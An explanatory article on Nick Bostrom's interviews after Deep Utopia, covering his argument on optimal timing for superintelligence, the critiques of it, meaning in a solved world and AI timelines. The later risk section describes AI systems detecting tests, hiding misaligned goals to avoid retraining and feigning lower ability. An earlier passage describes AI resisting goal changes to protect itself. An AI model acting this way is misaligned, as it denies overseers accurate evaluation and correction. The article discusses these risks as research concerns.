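# Nick Bostrom's interviews after Deep Utopia, 2024 to 2025

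## Why Bostrom turned from AI's dangers to its promise: the WIRED interview of May 2024

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who studies humanity's long-term prospects. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group at the University of Oxford that lasted nineteen years. He is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he also founded. Most people outside philosophy know him for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that introduced the general public to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe.

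Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that greatly outperforms humans in practically every intellectual field. He argued in 2014 that such a system could arrive quickly once machines came near human ability, and that nothing guarantees its goals would match those of its makers. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and nearly all of them would give it reason to gather resources, protect itself and stop anyone from changing its goal, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. An AI with a harmless-sounding task might therefore end up in a contest with humanity and win.

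The alignment problem is getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Bostrom separates it from the governance problem, the political problem of ensuring that people who have an aligned AI use it mostly for good. Failing at either could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The second half of that definition is important in his later interviews. In Bostrom's terms, a humanity that survives for a million years but never develops any further has also suffered an existential catastrophe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI with something like the full range of human abilities. By 2025, Bostrom used it to mean roughly an AI that can do any job a remote human worker can do.

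*Deep Utopia*, published in March 2024, assumes that alignment and governance both go well and that technology develops about as far as physics allows. Practical problems would then no longer need human effort. Bostrom calls this a solved world and asks what people would live for in it.

### The end of the institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, three weeks after Deep Utopia appeared. In a notice on its website, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Bostrom gave WIRED the same account in May, citing the hiring and fundraising freezes and friction with the faculty. In a statement to the Guardian, reprinted by the Oxford Times, he said there had been "a death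 by bureaucracy" and that most of the research team by then were not philosophers.

Oxford has not publicly given a reason for the closure. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*) that the university had "taken the difficult decision" to close an institute that had made an important contribution, and thanked the researchers. The account of the closure therefore comes almost entirely from the institute's side. In its final report, which Cherwell quoted, the institute conceded that it had not put enough into "university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with its faculty. A 1996 email containing racist remarks by Bostrom also came to light in January 2023, and he apologised for it, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

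### The interviews

Bostrom discussed *Deep Utopia* and its subject in many interviews through 2024 and 2025. His hosts included the podcasters Michael Shermer, Robinson Erhardt, Sam Harris, Johnathan Bi, Adam Ford and Wes Roth, the shows Nonzero, Hidden Forces and Young and Profiting, the consultancy BCG, and the London Standard newspaper. Four interviews show how his thinking developed on whether to hurry AI or hold it back. UnHerd (2023), a British online magazine, interviewed him before the book came out. WIRED interviewed him just after the institute closed. The podcast Clearer Thinking came next, and The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast that conversation as *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. The last interview, with Jonas von Essen, drew notice only later, when the mathematician Olle Häggström cited it in *Full speed ahead!* as an early hint of the position Bostrom took in 2026.

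| Date | Interviewer | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2023 | Florence Read, UnHerd | Extinction, government surveillance, using AI for human benefit |
| May 2024 | Will Knight, WIRED | Why he turned to the upside; pauses and bans |
| August 2024 | Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking | Meaning and human flourishing in a solved world |
| October 2025 | Jonas von Essen | Hints that he favoured moving faster |

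### What he told WIRED

*Superintelligence* was about the dangers of AI. Bostrom told WIRED that he wrote *Deep Utopia*, a book about things going well, because plenty of people now work on those dangers. The leading AI laboratories study alignment, and governments have begun to pay attention. Thinking about what happens if humanity avoids the disasters has not kept up, and he found most of it shallow.

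This claim is about which subject has had less thought, and a person could accept it without believing that the risk has shrunk. Its first half, that AI's dangers now get serious attention, is easy to grant. Bostrom's own institute observed in its farewell that questions once confined to the margins of one philosophy department now occupy AI companies and government agencies. That attention may still be far too little for the size of the problem, but Bostrom is claiming only that one more book on the upside would add more than one more book on the dangers.

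The turn was also less sharp than it looked. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* was about what humanity loses when technology comes late, and his 2005 fable portrayed ageing as a dragon that people have got used to feeding. *Superintelligence* itself ends with the hope of a jubilant use of what the universe has to offer. His later writing does show a clear change in whose interests he emphasizes.

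In the WIRED interview, Bostrom says he wants whoever leads the AI race to be able to pause at key stages, to check and correct a system before continuing. But he distrusts proposals that could lead to a permanent ban. Quoting only one of these views makes him seem either an ally of the campaigners for a halt or an opponent of caution. The views are consistent because his definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which a pause that never ended would cause.

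A copy of the interview has Bostrom say that it "wouldn't be an immense tragedy" if AI were never developed. This is almost certainly an error for "would", since the surrounding sentences and his other statements on the subject only make sense that way.

He had raised the worry with UnHerd six months before, when he welcomed the new attention to AI risk but feared that it might go so far that nobody ever builds AGI. The remark started an argument among people who share his concern about extinction. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reported that many of them mostly agreed with him. Its author doubted that the danger was large, though, because getting everyone to stop looked very hard and keeping them stopped looked even harder. The essay put the chance of a lasting halt at between 1 and 10 per cent, assuming that AGI is not too difficult technically and that civilization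 holds together for a few decades.

A reader who replied to *Bostrom Goes Unheard* made the better objection, that too much caution is easier to correct than too much boldness. If humanity is too cautious, it has perhaps a thousand years to reconsider, but if it is too bold and alignment fails, everyone dies. Bostrom's fear therefore matters only if a ban would be hard to reverse or waiting would do terrible harm in the meantime. In 2026 he argued that both were true.

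### The argument of 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Bostrom answered in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a pointless gamble by a healthy person. Bostrom thinks the better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease offered a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so anyway, and if the surgery works, the patient gains many good years.

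He limits the question in two ways. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, on which only the interests of people already alive count. It also keeps to what he calls mundane considerations, which excludes the possible moral status of digital minds, among other things.

The simplest calculation goes like this. Without superintelligence the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07 per cent, which works out at a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everybody immediately, then launching raises life expectancy whenever

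(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The figure is a break-even point for average lifespan, and Bostrom does not offer it as a risk that anyone ought to accept. It also leans on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same sum would give a threshold of one in three.

A launch can be delayed without being abandoned, so Bostrom next calculates how long to wait. If safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, waiting a year lowers the risk, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the loss from further delay equals the gain in safety. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months, with the risk still near 19 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of a little over nine years.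 The risk at launch is again about 19 per cent, because the balance depends on how fast the risk falls, not on where it began. When safety work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting reduces the danger so little that it is best to launch at once, even at a 50 per cent risk.

Other assumptions also change the dates. Someone who cares less about the distant future has less reason to rush toward a very long life and so waits longer, unless life after AGI would be so much better that impatience becomes a reason to hurry. Someone who values the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth also waits longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to see the odds improve.

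The part most relevant to what he told WIRED divides the time before wide deployment into two stages. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its forerunners. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects some weeks or months of very rapid safety progress at that point, then perhaps a year of fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. A pause is therefore most valuable at the start of the second stage, and in most of his scenarios it should last months or a few years. In many of them, it is even better to hurry through the first stage to reach the second. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the fixed launch date is replaced by a rule to launch if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

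So Bostrom's preference for pausing "at key stages" and his distrust of bans both have arguments behind them that WIRED's readers did not get. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early looks pointless and makes people unwilling to stop later, when stopping would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into military hands. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the halt, so that progress resumes with a dangerous jump. A short moratorium may become what he calls a "permaban". He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who means to go in but each time decides "not today".

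He therefore cares a great deal about who does the stopping. He would most like the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last too long, particularly if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, and the enforcement system might remain in place after it was no longer needed.

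Bostrom estimates that the front-runner currently leads by a small number of months, but in his own model the pause often needs to be longer than that. A longer pause would require agreement between rivals, which he allows for. If American and Chinese projects were nearly level, he says, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors confirming that the big computing centres were idle. This position is much closer to the campaigners' than his slogan suggests.

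### The case against it

The paper drew hostile responses from people who had learned to worry about AI from Bostrom. Häggström, who ranks him among the strongest influences on his own thinking, called the position abhorrent in present circumstances. His main complaint is that it gives no weight to the vast number of people who may live in the future. Bostrom's earlier work had helped to found longtermism, the view that their welfare matters enormously. Häggström also argues that the position goes against the wishes of the living. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept a 20 per cent chance, or even a 1 per cent chance, of being killed in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk, and he finds no mention of consent in the paper.

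Bostrom replied to criticisms of this kind in the comments under his LessWrong post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more complicated view, and that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to examine the components one at a time. His 2003 and 2013 papers had worked out what follows if future people count fully, and he saw no reason not to work out the opposite case. On consent, he replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and an analysis of the risks can inform that decision without taking it away.

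This is a fair defence of the method but a weaker defence of the text. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out in the same discussion that the paper repeatedly omits its conditions. It calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is for someone who cares only about people now alive. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that readers would take the surgery metaphor and the nautical slogan as a general case for speed. Bostrom had written that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but he conceded that Kulveit was probably right and added that he had no gift for being "on message". In *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2026) headed the item on the paper "so we should go for it".

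The basic timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future people. One commenter rebuilt the model to see how much this omission affects the results, and also found an error in the paper, which gives one optimal delay as 14.3 years when it should be about 31. The commenter supposed that people now alive would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this moves the best launch date from eight months away to 11 years away, when the risk has dropped to about 6 per cent. Those who wait can still expect about a thousand years of life. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years later, and none is immediate any more. If people would give up half their life expectancy, no launch comes sooner than 28 years from now.

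## What life would be like in a solved world: the Clearer Thinking interview of August 2024

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), host Spencer Greenberg asked Bostrom what people would do if AI could produce everything as well as they can. Bostrom was optimistic in the end, but he said that *Deep Utopia* "isn't trying to sell utopia". Much of the book is about what people might lose.

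Deep Utopia skips over alignment, governance and the treatment of digital minds, although Bostrom thinks those problems deserve most of humanity's effort. He skips them because an AI company, a government, or some process that involves everyone may eventually have to decide what the future should be. He told Greenberg that the book's "secret purpose" is to give those people something to read first. Otherwise they might settle on a stock idea, or on whatever their mood suggested that day. He hopes they will approach the decision in a generous, open-minded and even playful spirit. He designed the book as an experience for the reader, with no single thesis.

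The decision is hard because people are bad at imagining a utopia they would want to live in. Today's world would plainly be better without childhood leukaemia. But Bostrom says that if the improvements keep coming, the result at some point stops being attractive, much as it does with repeated plastic surgery. He suspects this is because people's goals come from their present circumstances, so a very different life looks like somebody else's.

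### Why people still work, and why they might stop

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that a fifteen-hour week might be enough within a century. American full-time hours had already fallen from 69 a week in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so his forecast had some basis. Keynes also expected that people would want some work to be content, and he proposed sharing out the work that remained.

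Output grew much as Keynes expected, but working hours fell far less than he predicted. Bostrom puts the drop at perhaps 25 per cent and says that "greed has triumphed over sloth". People took most of the gains as consumption, much of it of positional goods, which people want because they outdo what others have. If one billionaire has a 200-metre yacht and another launches one of 210 metres, the first has to build a longer one to regain the lead, and economic growth cannot give both of them the biggest yacht.

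Bostrom expects "something approximating full unemployment" once AI does every job better and more cheaply, because hardly anyone will then pay a human to work. Even if people always want more, he thinks that won't keep them working, because wanting more is a reason to work only if working gets you more.

In Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 podcast episode for entrepreneurs, Bostrom went further and called full unemployment "the goal". He meant that AI researchers have wanted from the beginning to automate work in general, and he complained that public discussion stopped at retraining the workers whom the first systems displaced. He also warned that children should still learn skills, in case the change takes longer than expected.

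He also allows for exceptions. Some customers care who made a thing or how, and will pay extra for a handmade trinket that is no better than a factory-made one. People may prefer to watch human sprinters or want a human priest at their wedding. The law may reserve some jobs, such as notary, for humans. When Bi asked for examples in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom offered "priest, prostitute, politicians". Being human is part of the service in all these jobs, so a better machine does not remove the demand for people. He excludes entrepreneurs because he thinks AI would also be better at finding new products and starting companies.

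Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of the consultancy BCG, disagreed with Bostrom about mass unemployment in *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, a BCG Henderson Institute podcast episode of September 2024. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2024) had explained why a month earlier in *Why AI will not lead to a world without work*. Technology lowers costs, and competition turns lower costs into lower prices. People then spend the money they save on new things, which somebody has to make. In the late nineteenth century, nearly half of Americans worked on farms, and food took more than 40 per cent of disposable income. Today the figures are about 1 per cent and 12 per cent. The American economy has added 120 million jobs in the past 80 years.

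This is good evidence about machines that replace some kinds of work and leave others to people. Bostrom, however, is talking about machines that could also do the new jobs. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz call that case "remarkably unlikely", but add that if it did happen, the fall in prices would bring unparalleled prosperity. They disagree with Bostrom about how far AI will get, but their view of what would follow is close to his.

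Other economists think that some paid work would survive even then. *What will remain for people to do* defines AGI as machines that outperform humans at every economically useful task, but still identifies three sets of tasks that would be left for people. The usual reason is comparative advantage. Machines are worth most where their lead over people is greatest, which leaves people the tasks where it is smallest. But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage anyone could live on, and the wage could be very low if machines are cheap and plentiful enough.

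Studies of employment in 2026 gave mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Neither result is much evidence about the effects of an AI that can do everything. Some labour economists now plan for that possibility too. One of the two main scenarios in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) is that human expertise loses its economic value.

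### From shallow to deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the end of demand for human labour shallow redundancy. It would change a great deal, including schools, which now train children to sit at desks, complete assignments and become productive workers. He would rather they taught conversation, physical wellness, and the enjoyment of art and nature. But he does not find the problem philosophically deep, since some people already live without having to work, and some of them live very well. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), agrees that a culture of leisure could replace work and praises this part of Bostrom's book and its historical examples.

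Deep redundancy is harder to live with. People too rich to need a job often keep busy trying to get fit, run a charity or make their home beautiful, but at technological maturity there would be a shortcut to each of these goals. Bostrom's example in Young and Profiting is a pill with exactly the same effects on body and mind as hours on a treadmill. You could still go to the gym, but he doubts that you would. Someone might love choosing curtains and cushions, but an AI that knew their taste well enough could furnish the whole house at the press of a button, and they would like the result better than anything they could have put together. Even parents might be doing their children slight harm by looking after them personally, according to a passage of the book quoted in Cuthbertson's Independent article, *AI and the meaning of life*.

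The pill works as an example because it supplies the mental benefits of exercise as well as the physical ones. If the pill lacked the mental benefits, people could still go to the gym for the way it makes them feel. Someone who has the pill and still prefers the treadmill must value the effort itself, which is the kind of value Bostrom later tries to rebuild.

Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumental condition" for a life in which humans don't have to do anything as a means to something else. He thinks practical needs such as paying rent and brushing teeth hold people together the way an insect's hard shell holds its soft parts together. He asks whether we would turn into "contented pleasure blobs" without them.

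In a plastic world, people could also reshape their own bodies and minds, for example by learning higher mathematics without studying. Bostrom told Bi that to make this possible, a machine would have to read the present state of perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to find and physically make a set of changes that added the mathematics without damaging other memories or altering the personality. He thinks this is a job for a mature superintelligence. Until then, reading and thinking remain the best way to change one's own brain in detail.

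### Five layers of value

Bostrom answers by starting with an empty life and adding one kind of value at a time. He first sets aside the removal of disease, poverty and other suffering, though he says this might be reason enough to want a solved world.

The base layer is pleasure. Bostrom admits that it is "intellectually uninteresting", but he thinks it might matter more than anything else on the list, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try the pleasures that will be available. The next layer is "experience texture", or experience with rich content. A person could take pleasure in beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, as believers do in some traditional pictures of heaven.

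So far this person is only a spectator. The third layer is activity that is worth doing for its own sake. Many activities need a goal, but in a solved world few goals would require human effort. The fourth layer is therefore artificial purpose, where people make up goals. Golfers already do this. They have no practical need to get a ball into 18 holes, but they adopt the goal of doing so using only a golf club. Because using the club is part of the goal, carrying the ball to the hole by hand would not achieve it. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves the goal of solving a mathematical problem without help from a machine or a drug.

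Scott Alexander doubts in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use a person's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much they would lift in two years, the contest would only test who missed the fewest sessions. And if athletes could buy or design their bodies, most of the skill would be in arguing about which bodies the rules allow.

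The same method can answer part of this. In Young and Profiting, Bostrom suggests setting aside pockets of the solved world where constraints remain, and players there could agree to do without the predictions as well as the better bodies. He also told Bi that ignorance might become scarce enough to save for special occasions, like a rare champagne. Astral Codex Ten likes the book's version of these pockets, zones without rescue technology where a climber who falls dies. But the review asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and begs to be saved. It seems that artificial purpose can survive perfect knowledge only if people can bind themselves to limits they may later regret.

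It will not satisfy anyone who wants to be useful, because the ball still does not need to be in the hole. The fifth layer therefore consists of purposes that come from other people and from traditions. Suppose A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wants A to do a task personally. A cannot hand the task to a machine, because that would not be what B wants. A now has a real purpose that A did not invent. B could even give A this purpose as a present, by coming to care whether A does the task.

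Bostrom called this example "a bit hokey", and Astral Codex Ten finds it "a little gimmicky". It is somewhat circular, since the friend arranges to need help so that someone else has a task. The everyday cases are better because nobody created the wish for that purpose. Greenberg mentioned that a couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written their friend's wedding speech, however good it was. A family that sends robots to perform its ancestral rituals has arguably not kept the tradition going.

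Religion may be less secure because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a superintelligence might discover which religion is true, if any. If none is, religious rituals are directed at nothing real, and if one is, going to church could become a routine obligation. Honouring a grandmother's wish to be remembered does not depend on whether a religion is true, so at least this part of the fifth layer seems safe.

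### Quiet values

Bostrom thinks there are many more reasons for doing things than people now notice. He says urgent needs, such as fighting injustice and preventing pain, hide what he calls quiet values, just as the sun hides the stars during the day. These values include honouring one's ancestors, keeping up a tradition, and giving a beautiful shape to one's life or friendships. If the urgent needs were gone, people could give these values more weight.

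Many of the quiet values are aesthetic, which matters to Bostrom's argument because the worth of an artistic act often depends on who did it, why and by what means. If lives became more like works of art, people could not hand the work of living them to machines. But nobody can check in advance how many quiet values there are or how much they would matter, which weakens the argument. Bostrom presents them as something he suspects, and a reader who feels little pull from tradition or beauty has no strong reason to expect there to be many.

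### Company without consciousness

Greenberg objected that company would lose much of its meaning for him if his companions had no inner experience. A friend had told him that she still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, and the word "still" worried him.

Bostrom answered that people might forget the question. Some philosophers believe that nobody is conscious, because they think the concept is confused, and they live much as everyone else does. Later generations might regard the insistence on human company as a hang-up of older generations. He also said that some AI companions may be conscious (which raises the question of whether people could wrong them) and that some might be better friends than most humans are. He added that he was not recommending any of this, but wanted to look past the first "yuck" and find out whether it was a prejudice.

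Greenberg's objection applies only if the companions are not conscious. In that case, the prediction that people will stop worrying does little to answer it, since people can get used to a loss and still suffer it. Bostrom's own remarks to Bi six months later support Greenberg, because they suggest that what a companion really is matters even when nobody can tell the difference. He imagined a robot secretly replacing a parent so well that nobody noticed, and said that anyone who cares about truth in relationships might already count this as a loss. He also named relationships as one of the areas where purpose is more likely to survive, because people value their tie to one particular person.

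### Feeling bored and leading a boring life

Bostrom expects that people in a plastic world could adjust their brains to be fascinated all day, without the side effects of present drugs, so nobody would have to feel bored. Whether their lives would be boring is a separate question, which he explains in the Young and Profiting interview with a well-known thought experiment about a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass on a college lawn. The man loves it, and in the evening he thinks happily about whether today's total beat yesterday's. He is never bored, yet many people would say that something is missing from his life.

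Bostrom thinks the kind of interest that depends on fundamental novelty would run out. There may be only so many discoveries as important as evolution or relativity, and after those scientists would be left with ever smaller details, such as the exact gut bacteria of one species of beetle. Individual lives already follow this pattern. A small child learns that objects still exist when nobody is looking and that other people have minds, and no adult learns anything so profound in an ordinary year. People also fall in love for the first time only once. Minds that kept growing for centuries would delay the decline, but he does not think they would escape it.

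Bostrom compares the other kind to a kaleidoscope, in which the pieces stay the same but the patterns keep changing. Today, people might spend a typical moment washing dishes or taking off socks. In a solved world, they might spend it performing in a drama far richer than Shakespeare, put on by a whole civilization whose members have sharper emotions and new forms of art. Bostrom sees no reason why this would have to end. A life could therefore contain fewer great discoveries than ours and still be more interesting at almost every moment.

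### What the answer leaves open

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much each kind of value is worth, and Hammerton complains that the book never works this out. According to a leading theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something good, which people could hardly do if machines did it all better. Bostrom responds that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and builds a theory of meaning that allows it. Hammerton finds that theory plausible but notes that the book does not defend it systematically against its rivals. The book also doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Bostrom describes the book as preparation for a decision, which explains the gap, but the people who decide will still need a way to compare pleasure with meaning.

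Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, asks whose life the book describes, since people who could change their minds and bodies at will would not stay human for long, and their problems with purpose might not resemble ours. Bostrom partly agrees. He told Greenberg that a good life in a solved world would differ greatly from a familiar human one, and might require people to give up some of their values. The examples of golf and wedding speeches are therefore most useful as a guide to the beginning of such a world, when people still have recognizably human wishes.

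He does think that people today have a source of purpose their descendants may lack. Human help is still needed to relieve poverty, suffering and injustice, so nobody has to invent a game to be needed. He told listeners of Young and Profiting that anyone who values purpose is living in its "golden age" and should use the chance to do some good.

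## How soon and how dangerous: two interviews from 2025

How long that golden age lasts depends on when machines stop needing human help. Bostrom discussed the timing and danger of superintelligence in two interviews from 2025. Adam Ford, who runs the interview channel Science, Technology & the Future, conducted the first, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick Bostrom — From Superintelligence to Deep Utopia* (2025) shared in May. The second is Hala Taha's episode of Young and Profiting, published on 23 June. She and Bostrom probably recorded it about a month earlier, because he says that OpenAI released its programming agent Codex "last week", and Codex came out in mid-May. Young and Profiting republished the episode under a new title on 10 April 2026, but the "few years" he mentions still count from the spring of 2025.

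### Earlier forecasts

Bostrom was writing about when superintelligence might arrive long before his 2014 book. In a 1998 paper, which he still lists on his website, he asked how likely superhuman AI was in the first third of this century.

*Superintelligence* reported surveys of about 170 researchers by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. The two asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Bostrom thought the researchers gave too little probability to later dates, but he expected a faster step from human-level AI to superintelligence than they did. Their median answers gave a 10 per cent chance that this step would take two years or less and a 75 per cent chance that it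 would take thirty years or less.

A year later, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that there was little information about how far away superintelligence was, so people should spread their probabilities widely over possible dates. Reports of his views tended to leave out that spread. In a 2014 profile, a writer whom the newsletter Nothing But a Good Time introduces as Alex said that human-level AI could well arrive within fifty or sixty years. That is close to the survey's 90 per cent date and more than twice as far off as its even-odds date. Looking back ten years later, the writer put the horizon at five or six years.

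By 2025 Bostrom could not rule out superintelligence within a year or two, though he thought it would more likely take longer. He told Young and Profiting that "we can't confidently exclude even very short timelines", and said in the same answer that it could take much longer. In the published transcript, which is machine-made, he says at one point "I think we can rule out" a solved world within a few years, but his next words are "We can't rule", and the rest of the conversation supports the second version.

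### The argument from computing power

Bostrom gave Taha two reasons for thinking that machines can go far beyond human ability. The first is that hardware can be much larger and faster than a brain. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while an AI can fill a warehouse. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary transistor switches billions of times a second, which is at least ten million times faster. Speed and size do not produce intelligence by themselves, so his second reason is that researchers may know how to use them. He pointed to current large models, which have much of the brain's ability to learn all kinds of things. Researchers have "possibly figured out a large component of the secret sauce", he said, and he saw no sign that the method had reached its limit.

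Bostrom's argument about dates starts from the growth in computing power that has driven progress so far. The amount used to train and run the best models grew enormously over the previous ten years, largely because people spent more on it. An academic could once run a leading AI system on an office computer. By 2025 the leading companies were building data centres that cost billions of dollars, and OpenAI's Stargate project was to begin with $100 billion and grow to $500 billion. Bostrom said that somebody might spend a trillion, but that spending cannot keep multiplying like that for long.

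After that, computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve, which is much slower. Suppose, as a made-up example, that spending triples every year and chips get a third better for the same money. Computing power then grows fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. If spending levels off and chips keep improving at the same rate, computing power grows only fourfold in five years.

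Better algorithms are the other main source of progress, but Bostrom suspects that researchers may have found the easy improvements by then. So if AGI has not arrived within about five years, the "timeline starts to stretch out", and people may first have to do more basic science, perhaps on how the brain works. He still expects them to succeed eventually, and he thinks there is a good chance that present methods, with some small or medium-sized innovations, will be enough.

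On this view, the chance of success in any one year is relatively high while computing power is growing fast, and drops once the growth slows. This differs from many projects, where each year without success suggests that success is a little further off. Someone with this view can take a date of 2028 seriously and also think that 2045 is quite possible, without being especially confident in the years between.

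The argument is weakest on algorithms. Human researchers may run short of easy ideas, but Bostrom himself describes a way around this, in which a laboratory finds a change that makes its existing models much more capable and those models then help to improve themselves. If AI does a growing share of the research, algorithmic progress could speed up just as hardware growth slows, and the wait would not lengthen.

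Bostrom does not think AI would reach human level and stop there, so superintelligence "might be quite close on the heels" of AGI. It would then take over research and invent the remaining technologies much faster than people could. He allows a few more years between superintelligence and something close to technological maturity, the state in which nearly every physically possible technology exists. When Taha was amazed that a solved world might be only a few years away, Bostrom answered "Let's be careful" and distinguished AGI, which might come within a few years, from the solved world, which would come at the end of the sequence.

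The five years in this argument run until about the middle of 2030, so it is too early to tell whether the wait will lengthen. Bostrom's language has meanwhile become more confident. In 2026 his website opens with the statement that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off", though it gives no year. In *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), the 13 May episode of The Most Interesting Thing in AI, Nicholas Thompson discussed Bostrom's timeline predictions with him and, separately, whether AI had already begun to improve itself, which could keep the wait from lengthening. Bostrom discussed timelines again in Rogan's *#2525*, released on 14 July, along with the competitive pressures that push developers forward.

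### What could go wrong

In the Young and Profiting interview, Bostrom described the dangers largely as he had in *Superintelligence*, and again divided AI systems into oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a task and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue an open-ended goal, such as keeping the peace between two countries. (The transcript mixes up genies and sovereigns.) He said that large language models had in effect been oracles, and that companies were now building genies, such as Codex.

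An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still be dangerous. It could tell someone how to make a more effective biological weapon, or help a dictator find hidden dissidents by reading everyone's letters. Bostrom has also said that AI well short of superintelligence could enable a catastrophe first. A biological weapon made with an AI's help would be one way, and the AI would not need goals of its own.

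An oracle might also develop goals that nobody intended. Bostrom compares it to a scientist asked whether a drug is safe. To find out, the scientist has to make plans, win a research grant and hire the right people. Similarly, training an AI to answer hard questions could produce a system that plans and pursues objectives internally.

Genies could do harm directly, by breaking into computer systems or tricking people into buying something bad for them. He added that nobody knows how a world economy would work with many genies pursuing different objectives and reacting to one another. A sovereign, the most extreme case, might be the best of the three if its mission fully captured human values and also took animals into account. But if the mission left something out, a very capable system would be steering the world towards a future that might have no place for people.

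With all three kinds, the AI may not work as its makers intended, and this becomes harder to check as systems become more capable. A simple system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a more sophisticated one may recognize a test. If its goals differ from those its makers wanted, it then has a reason to hide them to avoid being retrained. It might also pretend to be less able than it is. Bostrom compares this to Volkswagen, which designed cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. Developers often train AI systems in simulated environments, so he expects a system that understands its situation to consider whether it is in one. He said there were already "glimmers" of this in 2025.

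The comparison explains why passing a test may prove little, but the Volkswagen engineers meant to cheat. An AI would first have to acquire a goal that gave it a reason to cheat, and Bostrom's argument shows only that this could happen. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such goals. Beside *Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom writes that humanity spent most of the years since 2014 "on the couch munching potato chips" when it could have used them to prepare for the problem.

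### The probability of doom

Bostrom rarely gives a number for the risk. His clearest early figure is in his 2002 paper on existential risks, where he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This covered every cause he could think of, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. A 2013 paper described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question. In the surveys in *Superintelligence*, which covered the long-term effects of human-level AI, researchers on average gave an 18 per cent probability to an extremely bad outcome, on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

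The last two figures are other people's opinions, though they are easy to mistake for Bostrom's. People on forums have credited him with both "less than 20%" and "less than 50%", the second from memory of a lecture about the book. These claims are compatible, but without a recording of the lecture, neither is good evidence of what he thought about AI in 2014.

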